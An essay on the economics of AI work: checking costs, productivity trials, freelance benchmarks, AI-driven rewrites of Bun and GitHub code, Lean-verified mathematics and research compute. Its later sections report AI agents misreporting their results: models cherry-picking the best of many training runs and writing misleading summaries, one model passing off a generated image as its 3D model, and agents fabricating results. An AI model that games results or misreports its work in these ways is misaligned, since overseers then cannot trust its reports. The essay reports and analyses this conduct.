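Suppose a job costs $200 by hand, an AI attempt costs $5 and the AI succeeds 60% of the time. The AI then spares the customer an average of $120 of work a job. After paying for the attempt, the customer saves $55 a job if checking costs $60, but loses $5 a job if checking costs $120, even though the AI gets most jobs right.

| Success rate | Saved if checking costs $10 | If $60 | If $120 |
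|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $105 | $55 | –$5 |
| 90% | $165 | $115 | $55 |
| 99% | $183 | $133 | $73 |

When checking costs $120 a job, raising the AI's success rate from 60% to 99% is worth $78 a job. Cutting the cost of checking to $10 is worth more, $110 a job, even if the AI doesn't improve.

The AI's attempt is often the cheapest part of a task. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using that model as an engineer at under $6 an hour. If a human engineer costs $100 an hour, one hour of checking costs as much as about 17 hours of the model's work. But the cost of an attempt should include everything the AI does before it hands over a result. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a shorter output can cost more in the end if it leaves out something the agent then has to look up.

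By the same rule, a customer will pay at most *p* × *H* − *v* for an attempt. To bring in $2 trillion by doing a quarter of American paid work, AI sellers would have to charge half of what people are now paid for that work. If checking costs 30% of what the job costs by hand, customers will pay that price only if the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time, and at exactly 80% they save nothing.

### Errors that checking misses

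Let *m* be the share of wrong results that get past the checker, and *D* the damage each one does beyond the cost of redoing the job. The rule becomes

*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *D* < *p* × *H*

If the $60 check misses one error in ten, 4% of jobs end with an unnoticed error. The AI still saves money if such an error does less than $1,375 of damage. People make mistakes too, so only the AI's extra errors should count. If workers leave an unnoticed error in 2% of jobs, the limit rises to $2,750.

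A more accurate AI also lets customers skip some checking. Even a check that catches every error is worth paying for only if it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the damage the error would do. At a 60% success rate, a $60 check is worth paying for when an error would do more than $150 of damage. At 99%, the damage would have to exceed $6,000.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare three kinds of work, again for a $200 job and a $5 attempt:

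| Work | Checking | Errors missed | Damage per missed error | Saved at 60% success | Saved at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a thorough set of tests | $10 | 5% | $500 | $95 | $174 |
| Product description | $10 | 10% | $50 | $103 | $175 |
| Legal memo | $120 | 5% | $20,000 | –$405 | $15 |

AI sells first for software work largely because a company can write its tests once and run them thousands of times. A lawyer, by contrast, may have to repeat much of the research to check a legal memo properly. If checking costs as much as doing the job, using AI and checking its work saves no money, however often the AI succeeds, and skipping the check is dangerous when errors are expensive. Some software is also hard to check. A company can compare a replacement program with the old one, but it can't write a test for how a new product should feel to use.

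### Trials with programmers

In the best-known trial, AI slowed programmers down, although on this reasoning they should be among the first to gain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

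The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The work actually took 19% longer than it would have by hand, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In terms of the rule, prompting and checking took more time than the AI saved.

The setting was hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were already fast without AI, and the projects had very high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the actual result is the more lasting lesson, because many companies judge their returns by asking staff.

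METR, which ran the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most were avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

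*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes these data and estimates an overall gain of 6%, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, though the largest of 57 rough estimates is probably partly due to luck. The data don't cover models released since early 2026, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gains today.

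### Freelance and office work

Outside programming, the most useful evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

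The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably score higher.

The average project is worth about $600, so Fable 5's 15.8% success rate saves about $95 of work per project. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each. A client who gave it every project and used the whole budget would lose about $55 per project, before the cost of checking the work. Opus 4.8, with a $50 limit, would just break even. These estimates assume that the models succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, and a client could also do better by sending only the kinds of work a model is good at. Choosing short projects wouldn't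 help, because success rates did not fall as projects got longer, whereas they do on METR's software tasks.

Checking this work is expensive too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models' work. It then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while human judges accepted 8.3%. Even if it recognized every good result, more than half of what it accepted would have been below standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a checker has to open the design file in the right program and know what to look for.

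These projects, like METR's tasks, are clearly defined, so Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the available points on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research. No model has yet met the standard for employees on this work.

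That score is hard to put into the rule because a result that earns 65% of the points is unfinished but may still be useful. The AI might never complete a $200 job, but a worker might always be able to repair its draft for $70. With $5 for the attempt and $60 for the check, the total would be $135, a saving of $65. If the worker has to start again, the draft is worth nothing. The score doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

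### What users report and what they spend

Technical workers report much larger gains than the trials found. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know that developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed by the same factor, their actual gain would be twofold, which is still large.

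Company data on code also suggest that AI raises productivity, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers there became more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made those time estimates, and neither company is a typical customer.

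Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. AI companies don't collect that value, so the estimate is better evidence that AI is useful than that it brings in revenue.

Some employers have found that AI use can grow faster than the value it produces. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, published by VibecodedThis, reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and that Amazon closed an internal ranking of employees' AI use after staff gamed it. The article wrongly says METR's follow-up trial never took place, so its other claims need some caution. If the Amazon report is right, some of the company's AI spending did nothing but raise employees' places in the ranking. Uber's overspending is more ambiguous, because a company might also exceed its budget if the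 tool was worth more than it expected.

### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

A few very large projects have gone far better than these averages suggest. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says this took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

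Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing the code but not the writer's reasoning. Bun's tests, with more than a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the code only after every test passed, but he describes 19 known errors that got through. In one, a leftover placeholder cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached that limit.

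The stable release came on August 20 (Bun, 2026), 14 weeks after the merge. Getting the code ready for release took about nine times as long as writing it, although the team was also adding other features. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the backlog from Bun's own bot grew by about 67 changes a day in July. Agents seem to have been proposing changes faster than the project could check them. Claude Code had been running on the new code since June 17 (Willison, 2026), so the code was sound enough for daily use well before the release.

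Lockwood also argues that the $165,000 figure leaves out the test machines, staff time and AI use after the merge. He has no figures for these, but supposes the project kept costing $10,000 a day. At that rate it would have cost around $1 million by the release, roughly what three engineers might cost for a year, so the project would have saved mostly time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the lower figure.

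GitHub's rewrite is better evidence in some ways, because the team replaced the old code gradually while customers were using it. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software behind GitHub's coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three and a half months, around $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. His employer, Microsoft, owns GitHub and sells the agent he used.

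Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that colleagues built parts of the system and reviewed the work, so the popular account of one engineer doing the migration for $120,000 is true only in a narrow sense. He also notes that no human read all of the new code. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $200,000, more than was spent on the AI. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team relied instead on automated tests and on splitting the work into 128 separate changes.

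Both projects had an unusual advantage, since the old program showed what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex says agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behavior, which fits Bun's 19 errors.

Speed was valuable in itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old version, so a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. Sumner says he would not have attempted the rewrite at all without AI. Work like this is new revenue for AI companies, but since nobody would have hired three engineers to do it, their salaries are a poor guide to its price.

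### Two explanations for weak returns

If AI can do this much, why did so many companies tell Bain they hadn't yet seen the value? One explanation is that AI makes errors, and checking for them is too expensive in most work. The other is that AI is already good enough but firms haven't reorganized to use it, just as factories were slow to reorganize around electric motors. The difference matters to investors because a better model could remove the first obstacle within months, while reorganization may take longer than a chip lasts.

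The results from freelance and office work favor the first explanation. When a client would reject 84% of what the AI delivers, changing the client's organization won't help much. The second explanation is more plausible within software. Sumner and Toub got their results by designing the whole process around agents, whereas the developers in METR's first trial mostly fitted AI into their existing process. But Sumner also had a much stronger model than those developers, so we can't separate the two causes by comparing their results.

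The explanations also overlap. A company that writes better tests is reorganizing its work to make errors cheaper to catch. Many firms could probably lower their checking costs this way without waiting for a better model, at least for work that a program can test.

Startups could help show whether errors or slow reorganization is the main problem, because they have no old routines to change. If startups in law or accounting earn high returns with the same models that disappoint established firms, the main problem is slow reorganization. If they too spend most of their savings on checking the models' work, the main problem is errors. It would also suggest that errors had been limiting returns if they jumped soon after each new model in firms that had changed nothing else, whereas returns that depend mainly on how long a firm has used AI would suggest slow reorganization.

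A large company could test this more directly with an experiment. It could give some teams better tools for checking AI output, give others time and authority to redesign their work, and change nothing for a third group. All teams would use the same model. The company should measure finished work rather than ask people how much faster they feel. Randomizing whole teams would also avoid one problem in METR's follow-up, where developers held back the tasks they most wanted AI for.

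Sellers could run their own test by offering to pay for the damage their AI's mistakes cause. If hesitant customers then bought much more, fear of errors was holding them back. If they still didn't buy, the obstacle is probably how they work.

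## Research that becomes practical if the limits ease

Mathematics is one field where checking an AI's work now takes almost no effort, so a mathematician can let an AI attempt thousands of problems, discard the failures unread and rely on what is left. Other research is limited mainly by compute, because each experiment requires training a model. AI systems that do AI research need both more compute and fewer errors.

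### How a proof checker replaces trust

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and it checks proofs by AIs and people in the same way.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the claim that P ≠ NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. The question, open since the 1970s, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a large matrix, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The determinant can be computed without working out every product, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed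 power of the matrix's size *n*. The new theorem rules out doing the same for the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

*VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power *n*^*k*, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows any multiple of log *n*.

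Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Anthropic released both before any mathematician had read the whole argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that Lean certifies these proofs to a higher standard than journals normally require (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). There is therefore less reason to wait for a full human reading than there would be in most sciences.

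A day later OpenAI released a proof about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The method taught in school takes about *n*^3 multiplications, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the manuscript runs to 111 pages, but the file stating what Lean has to verify is short and readable. It defines which operations an algorithm may use and what the exponent means. A specialist can check that file in an afternoon and rely on Lean to check the proof. The result won't speed up practical computing, so it matters to investors mainly as evidence of what AI can do when something reliable checks its work.

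When checking takes little effort and misses almost no errors, AI can fail most of the time and still be useful. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and in October it published solutions to 372 of them, or 9%. It had formalized only some of these solutions in Lean. Within a day it withdrew three papers for errors (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and none of the three had a Lean version.

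The attempts can take little compute. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If that leaves out the failures, and each failure took as much compute as a success, the figure rises to about 32 hours for each problem solved. Harder problems take far more. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Next Web reports that this cost millions of dollars. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, from noze, reports that putting the proof into Lean took only 17 more hours. For the hardest problems in mathematics, then, compute has replaced reliability as the main limit.

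### What Lean doesn't check

If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) identifies this as the main risk. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is much less work than reading the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and one person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 22 working years to read it.

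Lean doesn't check originality either. In October 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was discredited within days because the model had mostly found solutions that others had already published. ZURB contrasts this with a batch of proofs from August 2026, which it says held up because OpenAI had written them in Lean. But Lean would have accepted the published solutions too. The August batch had a milder version of the same problem. Two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in it, according to Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*.

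### Sciences that wait for experiments

Few other fields have a check this fast and this strict. The times below are rough, but they differ so much that the order is clear:

| Work | What checks a result | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Minutes to hours |
| Making software or chip code faster | Tests and a timer | Seconds to hours |
| New ways to train AI | Training a model and scoring it | Hours to weeks |
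| Weather forecasting | The weather | Days |
| Chemistry and materials | Making a sample and measuring it | Days to months |
| New drugs | Clinical trials | Years |
| Economic policy | Often nothing decisive | Years, if ever |

Software comes closest to mathematics in how rigorously results can be checked. Engineers can even use Lean to prove that a program meets its formal specification, but someone has to write that specification first, and most commercial software doesn't have one.

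Better AI helps the research in the lower half of the table much less than it helps mathematics. Suppose a drug takes one year to design and four years to test. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four years, so it finishes only about 1.25 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing better candidates, since fewer trials would then fail, but the company would have to wait years to find out whether the choices were better.

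Without a strict check, AI-written science can look finished when it isn't. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open scientific problems, cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. A reviewer who reads only an agent's paper may not notice, because it can describe experiments the agent never ran.

### What more compute would buy

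Training a model involves chance, for example in the order of its training data, so two runs of the same method score slightly differently. Suppose scores typically vary by one point, and a researcher wants to know whether a new method is half a point better. One run of each method can't show this, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.4 points. With about 32 runs of each method, half a point is twice the typical chance difference between their average scores.

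OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, gives an idea of what that would cost. One run of its pre-training task, which uses models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters, takes 18,432 hours on an H100 chip. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, one run would cost about $50,500 and 64 runs would cost $3.2 million. The models would still be about 1/400 the size of Kimi K2.6.

University groups can rarely afford this experiment, because one run costs more than many American doctoral students earn in a year. OpenRSI has partners at several leading universities and still asks for sponsored compute. The same experiment is cheap for a laboratory such as Anthropic, which spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $3.2 million every 43 minutes.

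Reinforcement learning needs larger experiments too. One run of OpenRSI's reinforcement learning task takes 20,864 H100-hours, or about $57,000. To see how returns change with scale, a researcher might do five runs, each four times as large as the last. The series would cost about $19.5 million, three-quarters of it for the largest run. The results would give outsiders the kind of data that laboratories have mostly kept private.

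More compute would also help researchers study models that keep learning after release. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. A model can do this by using a record of earlier games, without any change to its parameters.

Updating the parameters for each customer would be much more expensive. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 customers would need 500 terabytes. Chips now serve hundreds of users with one pass through the parameters, which they couldn't do if each customer had a separate copy. Developers can avoid most of this expense by training a small add-on for each customer. But any model that changes after release may pick up new faults, so someone has to keep testing it even if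 compute is cheap.

### Safety studies that need many models

Some AI safety questions are about how often a training method goes wrong, and researchers can't answer them by training one model. Suppose a method produces a deceptive model one time in 20. A researcher who trains ten models has only a 40% chance of seeing at least one deceptive model. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 models, which would cost about $3.4 million at the cost of OpenRSI's reinforcement learning task. These figures assume that the researcher can recognize deception when it occurs.

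Cheaper compute wouldn't necessarily help safety researchers keep up, because it would also make more capable models cheaper to build. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because models can hide their misbehavior, which makes progress harder to measure. The paper recommends that companies track whether AI is speeding up safety work as much as other research.

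A laboratory could afford dozens of such studies. The main obstacles for now are how laboratories choose to use their compute and the high price for everyone else.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, which Mowshowitz summarizes as "closing the loop." Under this plan, models would do the work of AI researchers, which Chan and Padarath's paper divides into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to take over engineering before it could come up with ideas, and two tests from 2026 mostly support that expectation.

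Epoch AI published the first of these experiments in October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do all the work, from choosing ideas to analyzing results. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol's method, after they adjusted for its slower training, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

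Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns. Keeping the best score can make even a useless method look good, because the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Epoch's staff therefore had to check every result, which uses up much of the time that automation is supposed to save.

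Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had the human method in their training data but still couldn't fully match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test is somewhat unfair to AI, however, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked and left out the many human projects that failed. An average researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched that method either. The test also covers only one method, so 15% is a poor estimate of how much AI research the models could do. The misleading write-ups are a more serious finding, because a laboratory can tolerate many failures if its agents report them accurately.

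The other test used questions with no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for chips. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

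The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never really changed course after that. They asked for dozens of AI reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

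The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers is a very small sample. But the agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

For now, AI research seems to be like other work, in that agents make good progress mainly when a program can score the result, such as a model's training speed or running cost. That progress could still be worth a lot to a company with Anthropic's compute bill. The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts quick progress on such tasks but expresses doubt that it will lead to AI that improves itself across the board.

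Some of the checking is fairly easy to automate. A laboratory could have a separate program record every training run and calculate the scores, so an agent couldn't report only its best run. Judging that an approach has failed and it is time to start over would be much harder to automate.

### Whether ideas or compute are scarce

If good ideas are the main shortage, the extra compute won't help much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field has more companies than ideas. In his view, laboratories spent about five years scaling a single recipe, and making it another hundred times larger wouldn't transform what AI can do. He added that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment.

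The usual argument is that researchers have more ideas than they have compute to test. Kirgis and colleagues' study partly supports this, since its agents produced promising directions within hours but failed later. OpenAI's past spending is also consistent with it, because most of the company's research compute went to experiments.

Sutskever and his opponents disagree partly because he is counting ideas that work and they are counting ideas that might work. If a share *p* of ideas work and each test costs *c*, finding one that works costs *c*/*p* on average. If 1% of ideas work and each test costs $50,000, that is $5 million. A laboratory can halve this figure by halving the cost of each test or by having ideas that are twice as likely to work.

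AI might also help choose which ideas to test. Chan and Padarath's paper cites an experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If a model picks the better of two ideas 70% of the time and the laboratory tests only the model's choice, the cost of finding an idea that works falls from $5 million to about $3.6 million.

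Sutskever's strongest evidence is the transformer, but it shows only that one excellent idea worked at a small scale. Nobody knows how many good ideas researchers have dropped because they looked useless in small tests. With cheap compute, researchers could investigate this by trying a random sample of rejected ideas at a larger scale. If almost none of them worked, Sutskever would probably be right that compute isn't the main shortage.

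### Continued investment or cheap surplus

Compute could become easier to get in two ways. Companies might keep investing until supply catches up with demand, or a bust might leave many chips without customers, much as the telecom bust left cheap fiber. The two would help different research:

| Research | If investment continues | If a bust leaves surplus chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Very large attempts with the best models | Many cheap attempts with open-weight models |
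| Repeated training experiments | Mostly inside laboratories | Much cheaper for universities |
| The largest reinforcement learning runs | Favored | Few organizations could pay for them |
| Models that learn after release | Favored, because customers would pay | Small studies |
| Safety studies with many models | Depends on the laboratories | Favored for small and medium models |
| AI that does AI research | Strongly favored | Slower, with less money for new models |
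| Drugs and materials | Better candidates, same slow tests | Little change |

While investment continues, laboratories bid against everyone else for chips. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose during 2026 even as supply grew, so more supply doesn't necessarily make research cheaper for a university. The laboratories will mostly choose research that could improve their products within a year or two.

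After a bust, the price of renting a chip could fall toward what it costs to run. If that is 80 cents an hour, the 64-run experiment would cost about $940,000 instead of $3.2 million. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus in 2025, could do OpenRSI's pre-training task about 1,800 times in one idle week. Some of the researchers who lost their jobs at laboratories would probably also look for work at universities.

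But the surplus wouldn't last. Universities might have smaller budgets during a recession, and if winning a grant and hiring a team took two years, a chip with a six-year life would have only four years left. Governments or foundations that want to use the surplus would do better to agree on the experiments, and who will pay for them, before a bust.
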